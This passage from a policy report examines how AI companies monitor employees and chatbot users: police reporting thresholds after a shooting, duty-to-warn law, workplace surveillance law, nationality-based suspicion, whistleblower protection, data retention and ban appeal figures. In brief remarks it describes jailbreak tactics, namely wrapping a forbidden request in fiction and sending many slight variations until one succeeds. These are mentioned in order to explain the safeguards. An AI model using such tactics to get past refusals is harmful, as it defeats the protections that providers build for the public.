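These duties differ from the "clear reporting thresholds" that the Government of British Columbia (2026) requested for AI companies across Canada. Sharma also wants changes to the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable. Robert Diab, a law professor, thinks existing offences and the bill would be enough, according to CityNews.

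Courts and regulators may produce changes sooner. Victims' families and the province of British Columbia have filed more than thirty lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and the province wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it handles conversations that could lead to violence. Lee (2026) writes in *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part* that the province's legal theory is new and faces real obstacles. The Canadian AI Safety Institute is reviewing OpenAI's practices. The province's privacy commissioner has ordered the company to produce documents, and OpenAI has asked a court to review that order (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

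### How readily should a provider tell the police?

Suppose a provider's reviewers read violent conversations from 100,000 accounts in one year, and 20 of the users will later attack someone. With a low threshold for reporting to the police, the provider reports 20,000 people, including 16 of the attackers. With a high threshold, it reports 200 people, including 4 of the attackers. Under the low threshold, the police get 12 more chances to prevent an attack, but they also get the names of almost 20,000 people who were venting, writing fiction, ill or curious.

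Tracy Vaillancourt, who studies violence prevention at the University of Ottawa, called OpenAI's silence "a missed opportunity", though she recognised that protecting users' privacy is difficult, according to The Straits Times. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, thinks cases like this one show the risk of letting companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian* (2026). A company also has selfish reasons to stay silent, since each report shows the public that the company reads conversations and that dangerous people use its product.

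Cynthia Khoo, a technology and human rights lawyer, warned that AI companies could become "a private surveillance wing of law enforcement". People who fear a police visit may stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, including some whom it could have persuaded to seek help. The visits can also be deadly. In 2020, a police officer in New Brunswick shot and killed Chantel Moore, an Indigenous woman, during a wellness check that her boyfriend had requested. Prosecutors found the officer's actions reasonable and did not charge him.

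A low threshold is therefore much easier to defend if a specialist police unit checks firearms records and earlier emergency calls before deciding whether to visit than if every report brings armed officers to somebody's door. Most of the 20,000 people would never learn that the unit had checked. In Van Rootselaar's case, such a search would have shown that guns had been removed. But a provider can't control how the police respond, and it serves customers in many countries.

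Bruno (2026) argues in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* that requiring companies to report every disturbing conversation would overwhelm the police, but that the public cannot judge a reporting threshold that nobody outside the company may examine. An independent regulator could read a random sample of the cases a provider decided not to report and judge whether its reviewers had missed serious warnings. The provider would not have to send the names of everyone in those cases to the police.

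### The comparison with therapists

Therapists have faced the same question for decades. In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could have worked out that she was Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police detained Poddar at the psychologist's request but released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her two months later.

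In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person if they know, or by the standards of their profession should know, that a patient seriously threatens that person. California later limited therapists' liability to cases in which the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. People in an unspecified crowd at a mall might not count as reasonably identifiable.

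A therapist usually knows the patient's name and history, hears the tone of a threat and can ask whether the patient owns a gun. An AI company may have only an email address and a few pages of text. Its reviewers can't easily tell a plan from a short story, and no profession has set standards for reading such conversations. With an API customer, the provider may not even know which person wrote the text. These differences are good reasons not to impose the therapists' duty on AI companies unchanged, but they are weaker reasons for silence when a user has described a real plan, because the police can find out much of what the company doesn't know.

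In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Canadian Supreme Court considered whether a psychiatrist could break confidentiality at all. A man awaiting trial had told the psychiatrist that he planned to kill sex workers in one part of Vancouver. The court allowed disclosure when there is a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, the possible harm is death or serious injury, and the danger is imminent. This resembles OpenAI's threshold, but the court did not require a date for the attack, holding that a sufficiently clear and serious threat could be urgent even if the danger lay some time in the future. Under that reading of "imminent", OpenAI might have had grounds in June to report a plan against a particular mall.

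A duty to warn can also have bad effects. In a 2014 comparison of US states, the economist Griffin Edwards estimated that laws requiring therapists to give warnings had raised homicides by about 5%. Patients may have hidden violent thoughts, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. The states that adopted the duty may have differed in other ways, so this comparison can't settle the matter. Still, a duty to warn could have the same effect with chatbots, especially since users can move to one that nobody monitors.

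### What the law permits and requires

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally prohibits companies that store or carry messages for the public from disclosing their contents. In an emergency, however, a provider may disclose them to a government agency if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. A provider that chooses not to use this exception does not violate the Act.

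Congress wrote the Act long before chatbots existed, and it is not certain that conversations with them count as stored communications. OpenAI behaves as if they do. Its policy on government requests for user data requires a warrant or its equivalent before the company gives US police the contents of conversations (OpenAI, 2026). The policy makes an exception for emergencies, but the police must explain why they have no time to get a warrant. OpenAI normally tells users about a request before it complies, though it can withhold the notice if it would be dangerous. The company decides separately whether to contact the police itself.

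The emergency exception does not clearly cover a report to Canadian police, the RCMP, because the Act defines a government agency as a federal, state or local body in the United States. A US provider might need to send the warning through American police or rely on the user's consent to its terms. The Act creates less difficulty when the suspect is an employee, because it does not stop a company from disclosing messages on an internal system that it does not offer to the public.

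Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to hosting services, which store information that users provide, at the users' request. If such a service learns of anything that gives rise to a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety, it must promptly inform the authorities. The duty applies even if the crime is only likely, and the article does not require the danger to be imminent. A company that waited until a case met OpenAI's threshold could therefore break the law if its chatbot counted as a hosting service.

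It is unclear whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service under Article 18 of the Digital Services Act. ChatGPT stores users' files and past conversations for later use, which looks like hosting. But people mainly use a chatbot to get answers, and those come from the provider's own model. A court might treat the storage as incidental, or apply Article 18 to uploaded files and saved conversations but not to the model's answers. A company whose API deletes requests immediately would have a stronger argument that it hosts nothing. Even if the article applies, it covers only what a company has become aware of. The Act doesn't require providers to search all their users' conversations for crimes, and it gives them no legal basis for profiling users to predict who will commit one.

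### Warnings between companies

A warning to another company can help when each has seen only part of the evidence. Van Rootselaar had also made a Roblox game about shooting people in a mall. According to The Straits Times, Roblox told Reuters that it removed her account the day after the attack and that the game had received only seven visits. A game with so few visits would seldom attract attention by itself. If OpenAI had shared its concern in June, Roblox might have looked for her account, and the mall in her game would have made the reported conversations more worrying.

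Companies can share some warnings, such as a description of how a fraud works, without naming anyone. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, announced an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. WhatsApp's tip about the scam network in Cambodia was more specific and led to bans. Warnings about particular people need stronger evidence, because an innocent person could lose several accounts at once if the warning is wrong.

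Recipients should also treat a warning as a reason to investigate, not as proof. Companies that share signals about child abuse through Lantern, a programme that began in 2023, are meant to check the activity against their own rules before they act. Without such a check, a provider that wrongly suspects a security researcher might warn another, which bans her solely because of the warning. If the first provider then counts the ban as new evidence, it will become more confident in its mistake.

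In the US, a provider covered by the Stored Communications Act generally can't send a user's conversations to a competitor without consent, because the Act's emergency exception covers disclosure only to government agencies. It can share account details such as an email or network address. In Europe, it would also need a legal basis under data-protection law. If the engineer's former employer tells her new one that she is a suspected thief, she may lose the job and sue for defamation. The former employer could instead write to her about her duty to keep its secrets.

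### Safeguards during an investigation

A second reviewer should judge the evidence before a company bans a customer, dismisses an employee or tells the police. This reviewer should not see the first reviewer's conclusion, because people tend to agree with a colleague who has already decided. An AI model could help find relevant records, but the model that raised the flag would probably repeat any mistake it made.

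Someone should also look for innocent explanations, such as the engineer's handover, and try to confirm them. An investigator who looks only for signs of guilt will usually find some, especially in months of private messages. If a ChatGPT user describes a shooting, the investigator should check the surrounding conversation for characters, chapters or a school assignment. A fictional frame doesn't prove that the user is harmless, since people also use one to get around a refusal.

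Investigators should write down their reasons before they know how the case will end. The record should contain the evidence, the innocent explanations they considered, the response they chose and any disagreement among them. OpenAI's June 2025 decision shows why this is useful. If staff did recommend telling the police, a note written at the time would show who overruled them and why. The note would protect the reviewers, if they saw only vague fantasies, from being judged by people who now read the conversations knowing about the shooting. Written reasons also let a company review old decisions when it changes its criteria.

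A company should tell few people about a suspicion before confirming it. OpenAI says its reviewers have limited access to users' information and must keep it confidential. Suspicions about staff are harder to keep secret because investigators often need to question a manager or a teammate. They could ask the engineer's manager, without mentioning theft, which files she needed for her handover. If the manager has quarrelled with her, they should get the same information from someone else. When they clear her, they should tell everyone who heard about the suspicion from them.

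An emergency may leave no time for all of these steps. If someone is copying model weights, the company should cut off the account at once and investigate afterwards. If a user names a school and says he will attack it in the morning, the company should call the police without waiting for a second reviewer. That reviewer should still finish the check within hours, so that the company can tell the police if the threat turns out to be a scene from a play.

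## What does monitoring cost staff in privacy, fair treatment and freedom to speak out?

Careful investigations protect people already under suspicion, but monitoring starts earlier and covers everyone. It burdens some staff more than others. Foreign staff may attract suspicion because of their nationality, and employees who try to report dangerous conduct can be mistaken for thieves. European law limits monitoring much more than US law does, so a company may have to monitor its engineers in London and San Francisco differently.

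### What employers may monitor in Europe

In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the leading European case, the European Court of Human Rights ruled by 11 votes to 6 that Romania had not adequately protected an employee's privacy. Bogdan Bărbulescu worked for a private Romanian company and had set up a messaging account to help customers. In 2007 the company dismissed him after monitoring the account and finding personal conversations with his brother and fiancée, according to the American Society of International Law. The court's factsheet *Surveillance at workplace* (2022) explains that the Romanian courts had not established whether the company had warned him, why it needed to monitor him, or whether it could have intruded less.

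The Council of Europe's *Right to Privacy and Data Protection* lists six factors that national courts now have to consider: advance notice, the extent of the intrusion, the employer's reasons, less intrusive alternatives, the consequences for the employee and the safeguards. For the engineer who copied 400 files, these factors favour starting with work records and leaving her messages until last. OpenAI reportedly has a tool that searches everyone's Slack messages for a leaker. Such a tool would be hard to justify if a list of who had access to the leaked document were enough to find the leaker.

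Monitoring can be lawful even if staff are not told about it. In 2019 the court accepted hidden cameras in a Spanish supermarket because the employer reasonably suspected serious theft. It also accepted the dismissal of a Lithuanian prison governor whose phone had been intercepted for a year. The criminal investigation had found no incriminating evidence, but his employer used the recordings in disciplinary proceedings. Staff can therefore lose their jobs over information gathered on a suspicion that is never confirmed, although the court gave weight to the governor's senior position.

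The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) adds more detailed duties, including the need for a legal basis for monitoring. Consent rarely qualifies because staff cannot freely refuse. Most employers instead rely on a legitimate interest, such as protecting secrets, which they must weigh against the interests of staff. Employers may collect only the data they need, and must assess the risks before any monitoring that is likely to seriously threaten people's rights. The regulation also restricts decisions that software makes alone, so a company generally couldn't dismiss the engineer just because she scored 7.25 points.

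Collecting personal details is especially risky. In 2020, Hamburg's data-protection authority fined the clothing chain H&M €35.3 million because managers at a service centre had recorded employees' illnesses, family problems and religious beliefs. An employer that looked for the stressors in the critical-path model would collect some of the same information.

### The AI Act's limits

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble cites the "limited reliability" of such technology, as Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025) notes. The European Commission's guidelines apply the ban only to inferences from biometric data, such as facial expressions or typing rhythm. Software that looks for resentment in the wording of Slack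 messages would probably fall outside the ban, but the GDPR would still apply. The guidelines also limit the safety exception to protecting life and health, so a company couldn't rely on the exception to detect theft by scanning faces for anxiety.

Another ban covers using only a person's profile or personality traits to predict that they will commit a crime. Bird & Bird's *AI & the Workplace* gives the example of an employer that profiles job applicants by their past addresses or psychological traits. Software that scored staff only on predispositions could break this rule, but software that examines an actual file transfer is less likely to, because the ban does not cover tools that help people assess facts already linked to a crime.

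AI that monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act. Employers will have to tell staff before using it, keep its logs and assign trained people to oversee it. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

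### Weaker limits in the United States

US federal law gives private-sector staff little privacy on their employer's systems. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 restricts interception, but it has exceptions for consent and for the system's provider. A company can usually read the work email of staff who have accepted a monitoring policy.

Some states require more. New York employers must give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring, and California's privacy law lets employees of larger companies request the data their employers hold about them. California will also require businesses to assess the risks of using automated tools for employment decisions, with the first reports due by April 2028, according to Paul Hastings' *California Enacts New AI Safety and Transparency Laws*. But in 2025 its governor vetoed the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have stopped employers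 from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss people.

California also regulates background checks by outside firms. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) explains that the employer must disclose the inquiry, get written permission and let the person request the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate that a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". Sharing it would show a real spy what investigators know, but an innocent candidate who never sees it can't correct a mistake, such as being listed as the owner of a business that belongs to someone with the same name.

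US law protects staff more strongly when they act together. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 covers most private-sector employees who organise over pay or working conditions, even without a union, but excludes supervisors. An employer breaks the law if it spies on such activity or gives the impression that it does. In December 2020, the labour board's prosecutors accused Google of spying on employees organising protests and of illegally dismissing two of them. Google said it had dismissed staff for breaking data-security rules. One of the two had looked through colleagues' calendars, which could be a security breach or part of organising a protest. The Act would be less help to engineers whose only complaint is that a model endangers the public, because that is not clearly a working condition.

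### Nationality as a signal

The security argument for considering nationality is that a government can put pressure on even loyal foreign staff if it can imprison an engineer's parents or ruin their business. Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley made this argument in letters to nine AI companies in April 2026. The text, published by Banks's office in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026), cites a report that people with family or financial ties to mainland China are especially vulnerable. The senators asked how many Chinese nationals each company employed, how many could access model weights, and which jobs were closed to them.

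H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, told a House hearing in July that US counterintelligence had fallen far behind, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Jacob Coxon, who used to work at OpenAI and Anthropic, said he was "90% sure" that both companies already employed Chinese spies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. He offered no public proof, and the China technology analyst Paul Triolo called the claim irresponsible, according to Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA*.

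Even if Coxon is right, that is little reason to suspect any particular engineer. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 staff at the invented company are Chinese nationals, and so are three of the five people who intend harm. Nationality would then have a likelihood ratio of about 3, compared with 40 for the earlier hypothetical detector. If the company investigated all its Chinese nationals, it would investigate 997 innocent people to find three who intend harm, and would miss the other two. At Twitter, checks on Saudi nationals would have missed Ahmad Abouammo, who was an American citizen.

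Monitoring one nationality more closely can also produce misleading evidence that the policy works. Suppose 5% of staff of every nationality break the rules on copying files. If the company checks all 1,000 Chinese employees but only a tenth of the other 4,000, it will find about 50 breaches by Chinese staff and 20 by everyone else. Chinese employees would account for 71% of the known breaches, despite being only 20% of the staff and no more likely to break the rules. A program trained on those records would rate them as more dangerous than their colleagues.

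US employers also face limits under anti-discrimination law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination based on race or national origin, with an exception for jobs that require a government security clearance. The Immigration and Nationality Act protects citizens, refugees and many permanent residents, but not people on temporary work visas, from discrimination based on citizenship status. Companies can break this law while trying to comply with export controls. In 2023, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that it had demanded extra documents from permanent residents as part of its compliance checks.

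Export rules sometimes require a company to consider nationality. Showing controlled technology to a foreign employee in California counts as exporting it to that person's country. In June 2026, the Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign person to use two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended the models for everyone, including its own foreign staff. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June. Five Democratic senators later cited the episode as an example of the administration overstepping, according to CyberScoop (2026).

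Just Security recommends vetting staff according to what they can access and whom they deal with. Most employees would need only basic checks, while the few who could move model weights or disable safeguards would face much closer scrutiny. One US rule on military technology already works partly this way by letting some companies consider "substantive contacts" with certain countries instead of nationality alone. This is fairer than a ban based on nationality, but such contacts include regular travel and continuing ties with a country's nationals, so employees with family abroad would still face more questions.

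### Foreign staff at AI companies

Many people at AI companies could face these questions. Researchers from China made up 38% of top AI researchers working in the United States, slightly more than Americans, according to MacroPolo think tank figures cited by Antena 3. Mint reports that several Trump administration officials see employing Chinese nationals at technology companies as a security vulnerability. Google and OpenAI had already stepped up staff screening by June 2024 over fears of Chinese espionage, according to Euro2day's *Σκανάρει υπαλλήλους η Silicon Valley, φόβοι για κατασκοπεία από Κίνα*, a Greek summary of a Financial Times report.

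It is unclear whether such fears affect hiring. On a podcast released on 30 November 2026, the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue claimed that Anthropic "doesn't like" to hire Chinese people. He gave no figures, and Anthropic did not immediately respond, according to VietTimes' *Cựu kỹ sư OpenAI cáo buộc Anthropic "không muốn tuyển người Trung Quốc"*. The article also mentions reports that several graduates of a university in Wuhan joined Anthropic this year. According to the article, Yao Shunyu, who helped develop a Claude model, left for Google DeepMind partly because he considered Anthropic's public statements anti-Chinese. A company can lose staff over such statements without dismissing or formally suspecting anyone.

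A mistaken accusation also does more harm to someone on a work visa. An engineer on an H-1B visa who loses her job normally has 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country, and the administration has proposed ending this grace period, according to Rahman (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*. A company should therefore demand stronger evidence before dismissing a visa holder, but treating nationality as a reason for suspicion leads it to act on weaker evidence.

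### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department focused on a single country when it launched the China Initiative in November 2018, mainly to counter trade secret theft and other economic espionage. Prosecutors won some convictions, but they also charged academics who had allegedly failed to disclose ties to China.

One of them was Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Police arrested him in January 2021, and prosecutors accused him of hiding links to China when he applied for research grants. A court dismissed all the charges on 20 January 2022, after prosecutors decided they could no longer prove them (Yu, *Criminalizing China to Criminalizing the Chinese*, 2024). Chen wrote that he and his family had spent 371 days in "a living hell" (quoted in Axios, *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart*, 2022). More than 170 MIT professors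 had signed a letter supporting him. An engineer at a secretive company might find such support harder to get, because colleagues wouldn't know what the evidence was.

Being cleared does not undo the damage. Feng Tao, a University of Kansas chemist whose prosecution also failed, borrowed hundreds of thousands of dollars from relatives and members of his church to pay his lawyers, according to Freedom House.

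MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases under the initiative in December 2021. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and only about a quarter had been convicted, although many cases were still open. About a quarter of the cases included a charge of economic espionage or trade-secret theft.

*Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* (Kim, 2018) examined a random sample of 136 Economic Espionage Act cases between 1997 and 2015, with 187 defendants. Prosecutors failed to prove espionage or any other serious crime against about one in five defendants with Asian names, compared with about one in ten with Western names. Kim inferred ethnicity from names and treated defendants not proven guilty of a serious crime as possibly innocent, though some may have been guilty. The difference is still what one would expect if investigators needed less evidence to charge Asian suspects.

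Some mistakes were technical. In 2015, before the initiative began, prosecutors accused physicist Xiaoxing Xi of sharing information about a device called a pocket heater. They dropped the charges after experts explained that his diagrams showed something else. Gorski and Toomey (2021) describe the case as based on entirely incorrect facts, though they worked for the American Civil Liberties Union, which has represented Xi. A company's security team could easily make a similar mistake about model code.

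The department ended the initiative in February 2022. The official who reviewed it said he had found no racial bias in its decisions, but that it had created a harmful perception of bias. In a survey that winter of about 1,300 researchers of Chinese descent in the United States, 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% said they had felt pressure to leave the country. People who felt threatened may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares may have been lower. Even so, the initiative, which was meant to keep knowledge in the United States, seems to have given some researchers with that knowledge a reason to leave.

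### Why whistleblowers can look like thieves

Suppose a safety researcher believes her company has hidden a bad result from a test of whether its model could help someone make a weapon. She opens another team's test files, copies them in case somebody deletes them, criticises management on Slack and contacts a lawyer. Someone planning to sell the results to a competitor might leave very similar records. Under the critical-path model, her anger would count as another warning sign.

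A leak investigation can turn into surveillance of critics. In 2012, The New York Times reported that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had secretly monitored the computers of five of its scientists, who had complained that the agency was approving unsafe medical devices. The FDA said it was looking for leaks of confidential business information. Its software captured the scientists' messages to members of Congress, lawyers and journalists, and the operation produced more than 80,000 pages of documents.

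OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had shared a planning document with three outside researchers for comment, after checking it for sensitive material. He also said he had earlier angered managers by sending the board a memo about the company's weak defences against foreign spies. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal. Outsiders couldn't settle this dispute even with a log showing that he had sent the document.

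### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some AI company staff who report catastrophic risks. According to the text published by FindLaw, they can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly updates to directors. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her being punished, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway.

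Extensive monitoring could weaken this last protection, because a year of someone's logs will usually contain a minor breach. To make a convincing case, the company should have to show that it punished other people for the same breach.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes several other gaps in the law. Only employees responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents are protected for reporting a catastrophic risk that breaks no law, and it is unclear which employees qualify. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Contractors have no protection, although AI companies often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour. An earlier version of the bill covered them, according to the California Assembly. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation,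 though an employee can also sue.

Other laws fill part of the gap. An older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law, including a breach of SB 53. A federal law gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime. Neither clearly protects someone who copies documents to support a report. The EU's whistleblower directive does, unless obtaining the documents was itself a crime, and it also covers contractors. A US federal whistleblower law for AI staff was still just a possibility in December 2026, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*.

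### What a monitoring team should not do

A monitoring team should not treat contact with a regulator, lawyer, union or journalist as a sign of risk, and it should not read those messages. It also should not try to find out who used the anonymous reporting channel. An investigator could often identify them by checking who opened the reporting page just before a message arrived, so the channel should run on a system the team can't search. President Obama's 2011 order on insider threats similarly barred the programmes it created from seeking to "deter, detect, or mitigate" lawful whistleblowing.

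These limits could help a thief who pretends to be a whistleblower. The company can reduce that risk by controlling what data leaves its systems, without investigating whom employees talk to. It can block any transfer of model weights, whatever the stated reason, because nobody needs to take the weights to report a danger. If a theft investigation comes across a message to the attorney general, an outside lawyer could read it and tell the investigators only whether they may continue. Leaks to journalists are harder to handle, since SB 53 does not protect them and they may reveal real secrets. A company could lawfully investigate such a leak, but it should start by checking who had access to the secret and avoid searching for critics.

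### Does monitoring change how staff behave?

Monitoring can reduce routine theft. Pierce, Snow and McAfee studied 392 US restaurants that installed software to detect theft by waiters. Identifiable theft fell by 22%, or about $24 a week per restaurant, and revenue rose by about 7%. The researchers concluded that existing staff had changed their behaviour, rather than that restaurants had replaced dishonest staff. This is strong evidence about small thefts that many people are tempted to commit, but weaker evidence about a spy, who may steal only once and expects the employer to be watching.

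Some studies, however, have found that monitoring increases misconduct. Thiel and colleagues surveyed more than 100 US employees and found that those under monitoring reported more rule-breaking, though employers may monitor unreliable workers more closely. They then gave 200 people a task that allowed cheating, and the half who were told they were under surveillance cheated more. The researchers think monitoring made people feel less responsible for their conduct, and found that fair treatment weakened the effect.

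Monitoring has small average effects across many studies. A 2022 analysis of 70 samples by Siegel, König and Lazar found a correlation of 0.09 between electronic monitoring and harmful behaviour at work, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in that behaviour. Stress rose slightly, job satisfaction fell slightly and performance hardly changed. Most of the research concerns performance monitoring, so the findings may not apply to a system that only guards model weights.

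Monitoring's effect on trust seems to depend on the job. In a survey of 500 Australian employees, Holland, Cooper and Hecker found that monitored manual workers trusted management less, but found no such link for other workers. Engineers may therefore accept logging more readily than expected, although the survey predates software that can read all their messages.

There is little direct evidence on whether monitoring makes staff less willing to report a colleague. A 2001 survey by Treviño and Weaver found that employees who considered their company fair were more willing to report ethical problems. Monitoring that seems unfair could therefore deprive a company of some of the tips it needs. But such surveys measure what people say they would do, and happier employees may give more favourable answers. A company could test the effect by introducing monitoring in randomly chosen teams first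 and comparing how many well-founded reports each team makes.

### Monitoring that protects staff

Employers reply that logs can also clear innocent people, such as an employee whose password was used by a thief. Without logs, everyone who knew about the stolen files remains a suspect, and investigators may single people out because of their nationality or rumours that they were unhappy.

This argument is strongest for narrow monitoring that staff know about. If only 50 people at the invented company could reach the model weights, a detector with a 2% false positive rate would wrongly flag about one of them, compared with 100 if the company applied it to all 5,000 staff. Anthropic has begun moving its most sensitive work to computer clusters with strict access controls, according to VietTimes. Such controls also leave a foreign government with fewer people worth threatening. But they can't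 detect someone who plants a recorder in a meeting room, so a company that relied on them alone would have to accept some risk outside the clusters.

A company can tell staff how it monitors them without helping thieves much. It can disclose that it logs every access to model weights, who reads the logs and how long it keeps them, but not what triggers an alert. When it accuses employees of something, it should also let them see the records about them, so that innocent employees can use those records to defend themselves.

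## What do customers lose in privacy and through mistaken bans?

Customers may tell a chatbot things they would never put in a work email. If the provider misreads them, they have no manager at the company who can explain what they meant. Providers usually store conversations for weeks or longer to check them for misuse, and Anthropic can keep flagged ones for two years. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts and reversed 42,000 bans on appeal. These figures don't measure how many innocent people lost their accounts, because most banned users never appealed.

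### What providers store and who may read it

The rules below come mainly from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and *API and data retention*, OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and developer documentation, and Google's privacy and cloud pages (2026). "Zero retention" means that the provider does not store a customer's requests and answers after replying.

| Service and date of the rules | Ordinary conversations | Flagged conversations | When staff may read them | Exemptions, and the most capable models |
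|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, personal plans (July 2026) | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years in de-identified form if the user allows training | Up to 2 years; classifier scores up to 7 years | Designated reviewers only | No exemption; the same rules for all models |
| Claude API (November 2026) | Not kept by default | Up to 2 years, even with zero retention | Approved reviewers, for example after a flag | Zero retention on request; Fable and Mythos models need 30 days' storage unless Anthropic authorises an exception |
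| ChatGPT, personal plans (September 2026) | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Longer for legal or security reasons | Trained reviewers, after a flag | Temporary chats stay out of the user's history, but OpenAI may keep them for 30 days |
| OpenAI API (November 2026) | Up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm | Not with zero retention, except for images that may show child abuse | Zero retention for approved customers; OpenAI can withdraw it for particular models and customers |
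| Gemini apps (May 2026; storage periods from March 2025) | Until the user or an automatic setting deletes them | Up to 3 years for any chat a reviewer has read, even if the user deletes it | Even if the user has turned off saving | With saving turned off, 72 hours |
| Google's frontier models on Google Cloud (July 2026) | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Not under some negotiated contracts | Google decides which models count as frontier models |

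In June, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gave 30 days as the normal storage period for API data, but the company's November rules say it does not keep API conversations by default. Both pages allow Anthropic to keep flagged conversations for two years.

A flag therefore reduces an innocent customer's privacy even if nobody bans her. The company may keep her conversation for about two years instead of 30 days. In the earlier example of a provider with 10 million accounts, more than 99% of the accounts in the long-term archive would belong to innocent people. At Anthropic, the classifier's score can also be kept for five years longer than the conversation. An analyst who found the score after the conversation was deleted would know that the classifier had flagged the customer but couldn't check why.

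Courts can also demand what a company stores. In 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations as evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times. The order affected users who had done nothing to attract suspicion, and it included chats they had deleted. OpenAI told users that it normally removes deleted chats within 30 days, unless it has to keep them for legal or security reasons.

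### Monitoring without reading the customer's data

In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring that conversations with its Fable and Mythos models be stored, even for businesses that had zero-retention agreements. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attackers send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. A provider that discards each request immediately would miss the repetition. Anthropic promised that a tamper-proof log would record every time a reviewer read a stored conversation.

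Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that banks, hospitals and law firms objected to the requirement because they handle other people's secrets, and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models. Anthropic announced a compromise in September and released a test version in late November. The customer still stores 30 days of conversations, but in its own cloud account and under its own encryption keys. Software periodically scans the conversations for signs of an attack and alerts both the customer and Anthropic if it finds any, but Anthropic cannot open the conversations, according to Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*.

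OpenAI had announced a similar system in August. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company receives only an alert's category and severity. A customer who wants to appeal can choose to send OpenAI the relevant information.

These systems should work well when the customer is a victim. A bank wants to know if a thief is using its API key or if an AI agent has started breaking into its databases. They work less well when the customer is the offender, because the person who receives the detailed alert may be the one who planned the attack. The provider, which can't see what the customer wrote, then has to decide whether to ban the customer.

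When a provider has less access to customers' conversations, its mistakes can also be harder to correct. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that human reviewers help clear false positives. If the provider can't read the conversation, a wrongly flagged customer may have to give up some privacy to prove its innocence. A law firm might be unable to do that if the conversation contains a client's secrets.

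The choice of cloud company can also determine who reads the data. When Fable 5 appeared on Amazon's cloud service, customers had to let Amazon share their data with Anthropic, according to AWS documentation. For Fable 5.1, Amazon kept the data for human review within its own systems, according to HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*. Eligible customers could still use zero retention until the end of 2026. These arrangements don't help people with personal Claude subscriptions, which have no zero-retention option.

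### How many bans are mistaken?

Anthropic's most recent figures on bans and appeals are in *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The company published its figures for late 2025 in January, and the older figures come from *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and *Platform Security* (2025).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
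| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | About 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

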